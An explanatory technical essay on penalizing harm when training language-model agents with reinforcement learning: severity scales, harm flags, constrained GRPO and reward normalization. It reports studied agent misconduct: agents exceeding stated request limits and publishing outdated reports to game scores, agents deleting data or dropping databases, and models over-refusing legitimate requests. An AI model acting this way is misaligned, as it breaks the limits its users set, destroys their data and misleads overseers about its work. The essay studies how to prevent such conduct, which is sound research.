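Schmidgall and colleagues worked with panels of clinicians to agree on lists of 21 clinical safety risks and 18 skills for handling patients, which they used to build the difficult test cases. Such lists identify what matters, but they don't determine how many points a model should lose for an unsafe drug compared with an invented symptom. Five Google DeepMind researchers designed the structure of the reward. At OpenAI, the safety score followed the company's own content policy, although the human reviewers judged harm by their own standards. In both cases, the people who might suffer the harm had no direct say in the size of the penalty.

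Agreeing on which failures are worse is much easier than agreeing on how much worse they are. An ordinal scale only ranks outcomes, while a cardinal scale also measures the differences between them. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) tests whether a reward model can pick the safer of two responses, which requires only a ranking. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) uses a reward rubric with five levels of compliance with a harmful request. Level 2 is essentially a refusal that reveals a minor risky detail, level 4 is substantial help with small gaps, and level 5 is complete, usable help. The descriptions rank the levels clearly, but they don't establish that the step from 1 to 2 is as bad as the step from 4 to 5. A reward that fell by one point per level would penalize the two steps equally.

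The levels of a severity scale may not all measure the same thing. In OpenAI's scale for coding agents, level 3 depends on how strongly a user would object, while level 4 means that the behaviour is part of a broader misaligned plan, so level 4 reflects the agent's intentions as well as the damage.

Training on an average requires a number for each level of severity, and different numbers can reverse a ranking even when they put the levels in the same order. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which trains a model to describe images, has a judge list the differences between the model's caption and a reference caption, check each one against the image and label the severity of any error. Each error gets a weight based on its severity, and a more severe error must weigh at least as much as a milder one. One version divides the total weight of the errors by the number of differences times the largest weight,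 then subtracts the result from 1 to get the reward.

Suppose there are 10 differences, and one caption has a single error of the worst kind while another has four minor errors. If errors are weighted 1, 2 and 3 by severity, the first caption scores 0.90 and the second 0.87. With weights of 1, 5 and 20, the first still scores 0.90, but the second scores 0.98. The penalty is also divided by the number of differences, so the same serious error would lower the score twice as much if there were only five.

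Some comparisons don't depend on the exact penalty for a deletion. Policy B differs from A only in that deletions replace harmless failures in 1% of rollouts, so A has the higher average as long as a deletion is worse than a harmless failure. The size of the penalty does matter when comparing A with a policy D that succeeds in 95% of rollouts and deletes data in 0.2%. If the penalty is 50 points, D averages 0.85, below A's 0.90. If it is 20 points, D averages 0.91, slightly above A. The ranking changes at 25 points, so a developer choosing between these two policies needs to know only whether a deletion is worse than losing 25 repairs.

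## The case for a separate pass/fail signal for harm

People who disagree about whether a deletion is worth 25 repairs or 50 may still agree that the agent should not have deleted the data. Instead of a severity scale, some researchers would therefore add a second pass/fail check, or harm flag, that records only whether a rollout broke a safety rule. The verifier still checks the task, so each rollout gets two pass/fail results.

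### Four outcomes from two checks

*AgentBoundary* (2026), which evaluates agents that use software tools, defines separate verdicts for task success and harm. The task verdict is 1 if the agent completes the authorized task, uses the right tool arguments and leaves the system in the right state. The harm verdict is 1 if the agent proposes or carries out a forbidden side effect. An agent can therefore succeed at the task and still be marked as harmful, or fail without being marked as harmful.

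The two verdicts give the same four outcomes as in the database example, so three probabilities can again vary freely. Let p be the share of rollouts that pass, u the share that set off the flag, and q the share that do both.

| Outcome | Probability | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pass, no flag | p − q | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Pass, flag | q | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Failure, no flag | 1 − p − u + q | 10% | 9% | 10% |
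| Failure, flag | u − q | 0% | 1% | 0% |

Tracking all four outcomes distinguishes the three policies. A developer who tracks only the two averages, p and u, can tell A from the others but can't tell B from C, because both have p = 0.90 and u = 0.01. Those averages don't show that a perfect success rate would eliminate B's deletions but not necessarily C's.

Because this example contains only one kind of harm, subtracting 50 from the task reward whenever the flag goes off gives the same four grades as before. A policy E could behave like B except that its 1% of harmful failures consist of opening a customer file without permission. If both acts set off the flag, B and E have the same four probabilities. The flag also gives one violation and ten violations the same value, so the main objection to it is the loss of marginal deterrence.

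### Why some researchers prefer a yes-or-no label

A finer harm score is useful only if it is accurate. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) criticizes an earlier method, Safe RLHF, which learns its harm scores partly from pairs of responses in which people marked the more harmful one. Even when both responses are harmless, training pushes one score above the other. Safe RLHF also uses a safe or unsafe label for each response, but k responses give only k labels and k(k − 1)/2 comparisons, so five responses give 5 labels and 10 comparisons.

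In one example, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock, and the response is advice to call a locksmith or wait. Safe RLHF's model gave this harmless response a harm score of 0.80, which counts as unsafe. A classifier that Pandit and colleagues trained only on safe and unsafe labels gave it 0.05. Their classifier agreed with human safety judgments about 92% of the time.

This is a good argument against learning severity from comparisons, but it is weaker against a scale with a written description for each level. The labels also discard information about severity. Pandit and colleagues mark a response as unsafe if it contains anything that could assist malicious use, so a vague hint and a complete set of instructions get the same label.

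*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) considers two simple ways of combining the two verdicts in training and rejects both. Multiplying the reward by zero after a violation makes two violations count the same as one, and it raises a negative reward to zero. Subtracting a penalty fails if the task reward has no upper limit, because a large enough reward can outweigh any penalty. The proposed agent instead learns separate estimates of future reward and future violations. With a pass/fail task reward, however, a fixed penalty can outweigh the gain from a violation, which is at most 1 point.

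### A fixed penalty for breaking a stated rule

Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, tested a fixed penalty on tasks where an agent can earn more reward by breaking a rule. In one task, the agent completes computing jobs by running them locally or by sending requests to an outside service's API. The instructions limit the number of requests, but the software does not enforce the limit, so the agent can get more work done by exceeding it. For each task, Shen used one run to confirm that the agent could reach the goal within the rules, and another to confirm that a violation could earn more reward than any compliant run.

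The model was Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, and the training algorithm was GRPO. One version trained on the task reward alone. The other used

$$R = R_{\text{task}} - \lambda I, \qquad \lambda = 1$$

where I is 1 if the agent broke a rule at any point in the rollout, and 0 otherwise. A later correction does not erase the violation.

Let V_c be the task reward of the best compliant execution and V_s that of the best violating one. The penalty leaves V_c unchanged and reduces V_s to V_s − λ, so the compliant execution comes out ahead when

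$$\lambda > V_s - V_c$$

In one software-release task, the best compliant execution earned a reward of 0.87 and a known violation earned 0.91. A penalty below 0.04 would still leave the violation with the higher reward, while a penalty of 1 would put it far below the compliant execution.

The condition does not depend on how much harm a violation causes. The penalty only has to exceed what the agent can gain by breaking the rule, and raising it further does not change which execution is best. This is the strongest reason to think a pass/fail flag could be enough, because a developer can often estimate the gain from a violation more easily than the damage.

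The condition assumes that the agent's own choices determine whether it breaks a rule. When harm happens by chance, the size of the penalty matters again. Policy D succeeds 95% of the time and deletes data in 0.2% of rollouts. With a penalty of 1, it averages 0.948, so training would favour it over policy A, which averages 0.90.

Shen tested the trained models on 24 API tasks, twice under a restricted request limit and twice under a higher one. The work scores run from 0 to 1 and measure completed jobs, whether or not the agent followed the rules.

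| API tasks | Before training | Task reward only | With the penalty |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Violations, restricted limit | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Safe completion, restricted limit | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Work completed, restricted limit | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Work completed, higher limit | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |
| All work completed, higher limit | 62.5% | 97.9% | 89.6% |

All three models reached the minimum goal in every restricted attempt, so the differences in safe completion come entirely from violations. Training on the task reward alone nearly tripled the violation rate, even though the instructions stated the limit. Adding the penalty brought the rate well below its starting point.

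Under the restricted limit, the penalty reduced work from 0.908 to 0.689, but this drop is larger than the loss of permitted work, because some of the extra work done without the penalty came from requests that the agent had no permission to make. The higher limit is a fairer test. Under it, the penalty reduced work by about 3 points and lowered the share of attempts that completed everything from 97.9% to 89.6%. The model trained with the penalty still did more work than the original model, and in 93.8% of attempts it used some of the additional requests that the higher limit allowed.

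In another task, the agent repairs software and publishes test reports, but it can raise its score by publishing an outdated report. Training on the task reward alone reduced actual repair progress from 0.93 to 0.21 when such shortcuts were allowed. With the penalty, progress was 0.81, and the agent broke no rules in 48 restricted attempts. So when a violation inflates the score without improving the work, the flag can protect performance as well as safety.

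Even when tasks that reward violations made up only a quarter of the training data, continued training on the task reward alone led to violations that earned a higher reward than any compliant execution in 47 of 48 restricted API attempts.

Training with the penalty also raised safe completion on unfamiliar tasks, but the gain was smaller when several requirements interacted. In a release task where the rules for valid evidence changed partway through, safe completion was 53.1% after task-only training and 89.1% after training with the penalty. When an outside vendor's permissions also changed, the rates were 45.3% and 56.3%.

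The penalty was much less effective on a model that had already learned to break rules. When Shen continued training one such model, it broke a rule on the API tasks in 44 of 48 attempts after more task-only training and in 34 of 48 after training with the penalty. On a resource allocation task, the counts were 43 and 31. One possible reason is that when every rollout in a GRPO group breaks a rule, the penalty lowers all their rewards equally, so their advantages don't change.

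These results support adding the flag early in training. They are weaker evidence about severe harm, because going over the limit by one request or by a dozen got the same penalty, and Shen counted either as one violation. The rules were also stated in the instructions and easy for a program to check. Shen did not test whether larger models respond the same way.

### Penalizing the harmful action

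Shen's penalty applies to the whole rollout, while *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) penalizes the specific action that broke the rule. A program examines each action together with the state of the system just before it. The tokens that produced the action receive a penalty of λ if it breaks a rule and a credit of β if it meets an obligation, such as checking a customer's identity before changing an account. Li and Shi normalize these signals separately from the task reward, then combine the two.

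A separate penalty for each rule violation counters the reinforcement that a destructive command gets when its rollout succeeds. It also provides a training signal when every rollout in a group fails, as long as some of them break rules and others don't. A second destructive command in the same rollout lowers the reward further. But the total penalty depends on the number of violations, not on their severity.

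Li and Shi tested the method on TerminalBench, where agents run real commands inside isolated containers. The rules covered destructive actions such as deleting a directory tree or dropping a database. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on the task outcome alone averaged 3.71 violations per attempt over five training runs. With the added signals, the average fell to 0.66. The model trained with these signals also took about 13 productive actions per attempt, compared with about 4 for the other model, so it had not avoided violations by ceasing to work.

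Task success rates were 9.7% with the added signals and 12.2% without them, a difference well within the variation between runs. This is good evidence that the method reduces destructive actions, but because the model almost always failed, it is weak evidence about how the method would affect a capable agent's task success. On simpler administration and customer-service tasks, where models could succeed, those trained only on outcomes broke rules in nearly every attempt. The full method brought violations close to zero and kept success high in models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

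From these experiments, Li and Shi derive four criteria for a penalty:

1. It should target a specific action that a program can check. A penalty for failing to make progress doesn't qualify.
2. The task reward should remain the main reason to act.
3. A credit for the compliant action should accompany the penalty.
4. The model should be able to find the compliant action early in training, and the check should be hard to game.

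They added a few scripted demonstrations of compliant behaviour to meet the fourth criterion. Without the demonstrations and the credit, the penalty did not reliably produce agents that were both successful and compliant.

Penalties failed in several other experiments. In theorem proving, penalizing errors without rewarding task success reduced success to zero in all three runs, a form of passivity. In simulated airline customer service, general rules about the order of actions also made the model stop acting. Rules based on the airline's own policy prevented this, but on average they did no better than the task reward alone. Such rules specify which changes to a booking are forbidden, but not which of the permitted changes the customer wants.

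Replacing the program with a model's judgment worked badly even when the judgment was quite accurate. In a customer-service test, a 1.7-billion-parameter model judged its own actions. It caught every violation, but about 6% of the actions it flagged were not violations. Training on these judgments left 0.94 violations per attempt and no successes. Training with the program left 0.38 violations per attempt and a success rate of 33%, although results varied widely between runs. The advantage of a pass/fail flag over a severity scale therefore depends on having a rule that a program can check.

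### Limits on how often harm occurs

Even with a yes-or-no flag, someone has to choose the size of the penalty. *TherapyGym* (2026), which trains therapy chatbots, applies the same penalty to a violation in any of four safety categories. The violation rate was 0.43 without the penalty and 0.13 with a penalty of 0.1. Penalties of 0.2 and 1.0 often made the total reward negative early on and destabilized training.

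Constrained training replaces the choice of a penalty with the choice of a limit. If C is the cost of a rollout and d the highest acceptable average cost, the problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\; p \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C]\le d$$

The usual method turns the limit into a penalty whose weight, the multiplier λ, changes during training. The model is trained to maximize p − λ(E[C] − d), and after each step the algorithm updates the multiplier:

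$$\lambda_{\text{new}}=\max\bigl(0,\;\lambda+\eta(\hat C-d)\bigr)$$

where Ĉ is the average cost in recent rollouts and η is a step size. If the limit is 1%, the measured violation rate is 3% and η is 0.5, the multiplier rises by 0.01. It keeps rising while the rate is above the limit and falls when the rate is below it.

*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) adapts this method to GRPO. Its costs are harm flags, equal to 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. The average cost is therefore u, the share of rollouts with a violation, and the limit applies to that share. An agent meets a 1% limit whether it opens a forbidden file or deletes the whole database in 1% of rollouts.

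The limit also gives the agent no reason to reduce harm any further once it is met. In a small grid world, Girgis and colleagues set limits of 1% on stepping into lava and on running down the battery. As the multipliers adjusted, both rates rose toward their limits. In the database example, a 0.5% limit on deletions would favour policy D over policy A, while a 0.1% limit would rule D out. The developer no longer needs to state how many repairs a deletion is worth, but still makes that trade-off when choosing the limit.

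A separate limit can work better than setting the whole reward to zero after a violation. Girgis and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model to plan routes for a simulated car. The benchmark score is zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the drivable area or breaks certain other traffic rules. Training with that score as the reward lowered the score from 0.651 to 0.612 on realistic scenes, whereas training with separate limits raised it to 0.774. The model still did not fully meet the limits. It stayed in the drivable area 92.8% of the time, below the target of 99%.

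### When the measured rate is wrong

*Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) applied constrained GRPO to Qwen3-VL-2B, a 2-billion-parameter vision-language model that receives harmful requests in text and images. Han limited harmful help and refusals of legitimate requests to 10% each. A language model estimated the probability of each event, so the signals could fall between 0 and 1. The harm signal still measured only how likely a response was to be harmful, so more dangerous responses got no extra weight.

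The table shows average rates of harmful responses over three training runs, as judged by a separate language model.

| Training method | 1,037 adversarial prompts | HADES, an unseen benchmark |
|---|---:|---:|
| Standard GRPO, no limits | 8.9% | 28.9% |
| Limits, original probabilities | 7.6% | 23.6% |
| Limits, corrected probabilities | 4.8% | 12.8% |

The correction mattered because the multiplier responds to the measured rate. If the scorer overstates the rate by b, a multiplier that settles between its minimum and maximum holds the true rate at b below the limit d, or d − b. Han's scorer put the average chance of refusal on legitimate requests at 18% when the labelled rate was 2%. To meet a 10% limit, the true refusal rate would have had to be −6%, which is impossible. The refusal multiplier therefore kept rising and pushed the model to refuse less, which worked against the limit on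 harm.

Han corrected the probabilities with a few hundred labelled responses from training. The refusal multiplier then stayed near zero, and the model refused at most 2% of 400 legitimate requests. The limits helped, but they did not guarantee the same results on new prompts. The 10% limit applied to the training prompts, and on HADES 12.8% of responses were still harmful.

In a clinical test, constrained training made much less difference. In *GPAGENTBENCH-2K*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to act as a general practitioner and counted it as a safety violation when the model failed to refer a patient who needed a specialist. The original model missed 89.6% of these referrals. Standard GRPO reduced that to 83.6%, and constrained GRPO to 82.1%. The test included 201 such patients, so the two methods differed by three patients.

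They argue that a fixed penalty lets an agent make up for unsafe decisions with accurate diagnoses, while a constraint should not. In their experiment, however, they capped the multiplier at 6 to keep training stable. Once a multiplier reaches its cap, it works as a fixed penalty, and a model can keep exceeding the constraint's limit.

Pandit and colleagues use a fixed penalty weight from the start, but apply it only to the part of the average cost that exceeds the limit. They prove that the best policy exceeds the limit by at most ε if the weight is at least R_max/ε, where R_max is the largest possible reward. With a pass/fail task reward, guaranteeing an excess of at most 0.1 percentage points this way requires a weight of 1,000. In practice, they use a moderate weight that is not based on this formula.

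All these limits apply to averages. A 1% limit across all prompts could allow an agent to delete data every time on one prompt in a hundred, as long as it never did so on the others. A developer could set separate limits for the riskiest prompts, but each would still limit only how often harm occurs.

### Several flags with separate limits

A developer can recover some information about severity by using more than one flag. With one flag for deleting data, another for opening a file without permission, and the task verdict, each rollout has eight possible outcomes. The developer could allow deletions in at most 0.01% of rollouts and unauthorized file access in at most 1%. Policy B would then break the deletion limit, while policy E would stay within the limit on file access.

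The developer must still judge severity to set these limits, but expresses that judgment as tolerable rates instead of penalty points. Han argues that operators already state their requirements this way, for example by asking that a model assist with at most a few per cent of harmful requests. If training leaves the reward and harm signals unscaled, the final multipliers also give the penalty that each limit implies. A deletion multiplier that settles at 200 has the same effect at that point as subtracting the reward for 200 repairs for each deletion.

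## Whether the training algorithm preserves the size of a penalty

A penalty of 200 outweighs 200 repairs only if the training algorithm preserves its size. GRPO doesn't, because it divides each group's rewards by their own standard deviation. The resulting updates may barely reflect a developer's grades for different failures, even if the developer assigned them carefully.

### Why GRPO ignores the scale of rewards

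Multiply every reward in a group by a positive constant a, then add a constant b. The mean r̄ becomes ar̄ + b and the standard deviation s becomes as, so the new advantage is

$$\frac{(a r_i + b) - (a\bar r + b)}{a s} = \frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}$$

which is the old one. This is why scoring failures −100 instead of 0 has no effect under GRPO: with passes still at 1, it amounts to setting a = 101 and b = −100. *ViRA* (2026), which concerns agents that examine very large images, proves that this holds even if a and b differ from group to group. It also proves that the squared advantages in a group always average 1, unless all the rewards are equal. Each group therefore has the same total to share out, however bad its worst outcome.

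If a group contains only two reward levels, the size of the gap between them doesn't affect the standardized advantages, because shifting and rescaling can turn any two levels into 1 and 0. Suppose seven of eight rollouts repair the database cleanly and the eighth fails. The failure gets an advantage of −√7 (about −2.65) whether the agent gave up harmlessly (a grade of 0) or deleted customer data (−50).

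Trivial penalties grow for the same reason. If all eight rollouts fail harmlessly and one is penalized 0.01 for leaving a temporary file behind, that rollout also gets −2.65. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) trained language-model agents on simulated household tasks and added a small reward for predicting their next observation. When every attempt in a group failed, this reward supplied most of the variation, and GRPO enlarged it. Coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 all produced peak advantages of between 7 and 9, and all three runs ended with success rates of 1% or less. (Wang's software normalizes over up to 200 individual steps, which allows larger advantages than a group of eight does.) Removing only the division by the standard deviation restored the success rate to that of training without the extra reward. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) reports a similar collapse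 from a length penalty with a coefficient of 0.01.

*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that normalization removes shifts and rescalings of a reward but not nonlinear changes. When a group contains three reward levels, moving one relative to the other two changes the advantages, though often not in the way a developer would want.

### Eight rollouts with one deletion

Suppose a group has four clean repairs, three harmless failures and one failure that deletes customer data. The repairs get 1 and the harmless failures get 0. The table shows the advantages under four possible grades for the deletion.

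| Grade for the deletion | Repair | Harmless failure | Deletion | Gap between repair and harmless failure |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 | 2.00 |
| −1 | 0.90 | −0.54 | −1.98 | 1.44 |
| −50 | 0.40 | 0.34 | −2.64 | 0.06 |
| −500 | 0.38 | 0.37 | −2.65 | 0.006 |

With a grade of −50, the mean is −5.75 and the standard deviation is 16.73, so a repair gets (1 + 5.75)/16.73 = 0.40. A harmless failure is above the mean, so the update makes it more likely. This happens with any grade below −4, because that makes the group's mean negative.

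The deletion's advantage can't fall below −√7. If its reward differs from the group mean by d, the other seven deviations add up to −d. The sum of their squares is smallest when all seven are equal, at d²/7. The variance is therefore at least (d² + d²/7)/8 = d²/7, so the advantage, which is d divided by the standard deviation, is at most √7 in size. For a group of G rollouts, the limit is √(G − 1). The limit is slightly lower in software that divides by G − 1 instead of G when computing the variance, about 2.47 for a group of eight.

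If the penalty is raised from 50 to 500, training therefore discourages the deletion about as strongly as before, but favors repairs over harmless failures only a tenth as strongly.

Within this group, the grades keep their proportions. With the deletion graded −50, the gap between a harmless failure and the deletion is still 50 times the gap between a repair and a harmless failure. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* notes that the divisor is the same for every rollout in a group, so it changes the size of the group's update but not the relative weights. The distortion appears between groups. In a group with four repairs, four harmless failures and no deletion, the gap between a repair and a failure is 2. The deletion's gap in the group with the deletion is 2.99, so across the two groups a deletion counts about 1.5 times as much as a lost repair, instead of the 50 times the developer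 asked for.

### Normalizing each reward separately

Developers who use several rewards usually add them up before GRPO normalizes the total, and this loses information too. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, January 2026) illustrates the problem with two rollouts and two pass/fail rewards. If one rollout passes neither check, the totals are 0 and 1 when the other passes one check, and 0 and 2 when it passes both. GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 in both cases (when the standard deviation is calculated by dividing by G − 1).

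The paper's method, GDPO, normalizes each reward within the group, adds the normalized rewards, and then rescales the sums across the whole batch of prompts. Before this rescaling, the first pair still gets −0.71 and +0.71, while the second gets −1.41 and +1.41.

*BalCapRLa* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) extends the point to continuous scores. If the other rollouts stay the same, GRPO gives a rollout the same advantage for any combination of rewards with the same total. With a deletion penalty of 1, for example, a repair that deletes data has the same total as a harmless failure. GDPO can usually distinguish the two.

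Liu, Dong and colleagues tested GDPO on small models. In the first experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to call software tools, with one reward for the right call and another for the right format. The figures are averages over five runs.

| Tool calling | Before training | GRPO | GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | GDPO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Accuracy | 17.9% | 30.2% | 29.3% | 32.8% |
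| Correct format | 4.7% | 76.3% | 0% | 80.7% |

In mathematics, the two rewards were for a correct answer and for staying within 4,000 tokens. On AIME problems, another 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 29.4% after GDPO and 23.1% after GRPO, and exceeded the limit in 6.5% and 10.8% of responses, respectively. Neither method improved on the model's original accuracy of 29.8%, but both reduced the share of responses over the limit, which was originally 91.5%. In programming, there was a third reward for code that ran without errors. Programs written by the models trained with GDPO and GRPO passed about the same share of tests, but those from the GDPO model had fewer bugs on all four benchmarks.

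Other results are mixed. Chen, van Krieken and colleagues (2026), in *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning*, report that GDPO raised average accuracy by 2% over GRPO on questions about images. *What Broke & Why* records four attempts to normalize each component of a reward separately, none of which beat the existing method. It attributes the failures mainly to auxiliary rewards diluting the signal for correct answers, though one run also ran out of memory.

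Separate normalization doesn't guarantee that the model will follow a developer's priorities either. When Liu, Dong and colleagues cut the weight on the length reward from 1 to 0.5, the share of overlong responses hardly changed under either method. It changed clearly only at 0.25. They think the easier reward dominates unless its weight is much lower than the other's. Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. With GDPO, this raised a 7-billion-parameter model's AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, though overlong responses rose from 0.2% to 12.3%.

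### What happens to a rare harm flag

In the group of eight, GDPO would normalize the task reward and the harm flag separately. Four rollouts pass and four fail, so the task advantages are +1 and −1. Only the deletion is flagged, so its normalized flag is 2.65, and the other seven rollouts each get −0.38. Subtracting the normalized flag from the task advantage gives 1.38 for a repair, −0.62 for a harmless failure and −3.65 for the deletion. The update again discourages harmless failures, and the gap between them and repairs is back to 2.

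But normalizing each reward separately removes the size of the penalty. *MO-GRPO* (2025), which also normalizes this way, proves that multiplying any one reward by a positive constant has no effect, so a flag worth 50 points gives the same advantages as a flag worth 1. If the developer uses a graded harm score instead, a group where one rollout left a stray file will have the same normalized harm as a group where one rollout made a deletion, as long as the other rollouts did no harm.

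The developer can restore the penalty's size by multiplying the normalized flag by a weight w, but the effective penalty then depends on how common the harm is. If a share u of the group is flagged, the gap between flagged and unflagged rollouts is w/√(u(1 − u)). The gap falls from 3.0w when one rollout in eight deletes data to 2w when four do.

With very large groups, the average update is

$$\frac{\nabla_\theta p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} - w\,\frac{\nabla_\theta u}{\sqrt{u(1-u)}}$$

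where p is the success rate and u is now the policy's harm rate. Training therefore treats one deletion as equal to w√(p(1 − p)/(u(1 − u))) lost repairs. At a success rate of 90% and w = 1, a deletion is worth 3 repairs if it happens in 1% of rollouts, and 1 repair if it happens in 10%. To set the price at 50 repairs, a developer would need a weight of about 17 in the first case and 50 in the second, and would have to keep adjusting it as the model improved.

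Girgis and colleagues nevertheless found that for constrained training, normalizing first and applying the weights afterwards is better than the reverse. If the reward is R − λC, where C is the harm flag, normalizing the total gives the flag an effective weight of

$$\tilde\lambda = \lambda\,\frac{\sigma_C}{\sigma_{R-\lambda C}}$$

where σ is a standard deviation within the group. For the group of eight with λ = 50, the effective weight is 0.99 for harm and 0.03 for the task. Raising λ further can hardly increase the first number, so it mainly lowers the second.

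In their driving experiment, the car stayed in the drivable area in 88.7% of realistic scenes with the total normalized, about 4 percentage points less than with separate normalization. They also trained models to give short answers to school mathematics problems, with correctness as one of the constraints. A 7-billion-parameter model got 73.1% right with the total normalized and 88.7% with separate normalization. These constraints were yes-or-no checks with adjustable multipliers, so the experiments did not require a penalty to keep a fixed size.

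### Other remedies for the same group

Several alternatives keep more of the penalty's size. The table applies them to the group of eight with the deletion at −50. The last column shows how many repairs in another group would offset one deletion. It divides the gap between harmless failure and deletion in this group by the gap between repair and failure in a group with four repairs and four harmless failures.

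| Method | Repair | Harmless failure | Deletion | Price of a deletion in repairs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GRPO | 0.40 | 0.34 | −2.64 | 1.5 |
| Separate normalization, equal weights | 1.38 | −0.62 | −3.65 | 1.5 |
| Subtract the group mean only | 6.75 | 5.75 | −44.25 | 50 |
| Subtract the group mean, divide by the batch's standard deviation | 1.60 | 1.37 | −10.51 | 50 |
| Learned critic that predicts 0.40 | 0.60 | −0.40 | −50.40 | 50 |
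| Fixed harm advantage of −50 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −50.00 | 24.5 |

**Dropping the standard deviation** is the simplest way to preserve the grades. Harmless failures in this group still get a positive advantage, but repairs get one a full point higher. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) takes this approach and multiplies the result by a fixed factor of 6. In its example, GRPO can treat the differences in quality between scores of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55 as similar to those between scores of 0, 0.5 and 1. Rewards rose faster and peaked higher without dividing by the standard deviation. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) also found a benefit with noisy continuous scores, but little effect with pass/fail rewards in mathematics.

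Removing the division makes training less stable. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the change as reducing bias but making gradients vary more. In the tool-calling experiment, the model trained without the division never learned the format, possibly because the correctness reward, which ranged from −3 to 3, dominated the format reward, which ranged only from 0 to 1. A deletion penalty of 50 would create a far larger imbalance.

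One version of *REINFORCE++* (2025) subtracts each group's mean and then divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. *Part I* (2025), a comparison of training techniques for reasoning, found that this combination did better than dividing by each group's own standard deviation. *SeeUPO* (2026) proves that normalizing with the same constants for every rollout in a batch leaves the best policy for that update unchanged. GRPO's group-by-group scaling does not guarantee this.

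Within a batch, a deletion therefore still counts as much as 50 repairs, but a rare deletion reduces the effect of every other group in the batch. The table assumes a batch of 16 groups, in which the other 15 each have four repairs and four harmless failures. Without the deletion, the batch's standard deviation would be about 0.5. The deletion raises it to 4.21, so the other 15 groups contribute about an eighth as much to training as they otherwise would.

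**A learned critic** predicts the average grade from many earlier rollouts, so one unlucky group doesn't move the baseline much. If the policy passes half the time and deletes data in 0.2% of rollouts, an accurate critic predicts 0.5 − 50 × 0.002 = 0.40, and harmless failures stay below the baseline. But the critic has to learn that prediction from very few deletions, and many implementations of PPO then normalize the advantages across the batch, which brings back the shrinkage.

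Safe reinforcement learning often uses two critics. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one that predicts future reward and another that predicts future safety costs, with an adjustable multiplier to combine them. Girgis and colleagues compared their method with a version of PPO that uses a critic and the same kind of multiplier. In driving, the PPO version scored 0.737 on realistic scenes, slightly below their method, and 0.536 on synthetic ones, slightly above it. In mathematics, the PPO version was clearly worse than their method with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and about equal with a 7-billion-parameter one.

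**A fixed harm advantage.** Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, keep the harm flag out of the normalization altogether. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model to talk with simulated dementia patients. A safety judge flagged conversations in which the caregiver did something such as endorsing or permitting a dangerous act. An unflagged conversation gets its normal advantage, and a flagged one gets −λ whatever else it achieved:

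$$A = \begin{cases} A_{\text{care}} & \text{if the flag is off}\\ -\lambda & \text{if the flag is on}\end{cases}$$

| Training method | Conversations with a violation | Quality of care (0 to 1) |
|---|---:|---:|
| PPO, rewards added together | 12.3% | 0.61 |
| GRPO, rewards added together | 11.5% | 0.67 |
| GDPO | 7.6% | 0.74 |
| GDPO with the fixed harm advantage | 2.8% | 0.72 |
| Full method | 2.1% | 0.82 |

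The third and fourth rows are the most useful to compare because they differ only in how training uses the flag. Violations fell by almost two-thirds, with a small loss in quality. The full method also gave feedback on each turn of the conversation and replaced standardized scores with ranks. Together, these changes more than made up for the loss in quality.

The experiment gave every violation the same −λ, so it didn't test graded harm, but a developer could choose a different λ for each level of severity. The developer would need to choose these values carefully because the task advantages are still on GRPO's scale. With four repairs and four harmless failures, a repair's advantage is 2 points higher than a harmless failure's. A deletion with an advantage of −50 is 49 points below a harmless failure, which is equivalent to about 25 repairs. To make the penalty equivalent to 50 repairs,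 the deletion's advantage would have to be −101.

### Extreme rewards treated as errors

In *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) measured how much a single extreme reward reduces the contrast among the other answers in its group. They took 5,000 groups of 16 answers to mathematics problems, scored by a learned reward model, and altered one reward at a time. Shifting a reward by four standard deviations of all the saved rewards left 14.5% of that contrast, and shifting it by 16 left 3.6%.

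They assume that the extreme reward is a scoring error, so they limit its influence. They replace the mean with an estimate that outliers hardly affect, then compress each reward's distance u from that estimate to u/√(1 + u²), which stays below 1 in size. This preserved 52% of the contrast at the largest shift. In actual training with the learned reward model, this part of their method raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by 1 percentage point.

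The remedy works poorly for graded harm because an algorithm that receives only the reward cannot distinguish a scoring error from a real disaster. In its simplest form, with the deletion scored at −50, the remedy would give the group of eight advantages of about 0.94 for repairs, −0.65 for harmless failures and −1.80 for the deletion. This restores the contrast between repairs and harmless failures, but scoring the deletion at −5 would give it almost the same advantage, −1.78.

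### Gradient clipping and adaptive optimizers

Gradient clipping can still reduce the effect of a large advantage on the model's parameters. It scales down the gradient of a whole batch if its length exceeds a set maximum. Suppose the maximum is 1, the ordinary rollouts contribute a gradient of length 0.5, and a deletion with a penalty of 50 contributes one of length 20 in an unrelated direction. Clipping divides both by about 20, leaving 0.025 for the ordinary rollouts and about 1 for the deletion. With a penalty of 500, the deletion's contribution after clipping is still about 1, while that of the ordinary rollouts falls to 0.0025.

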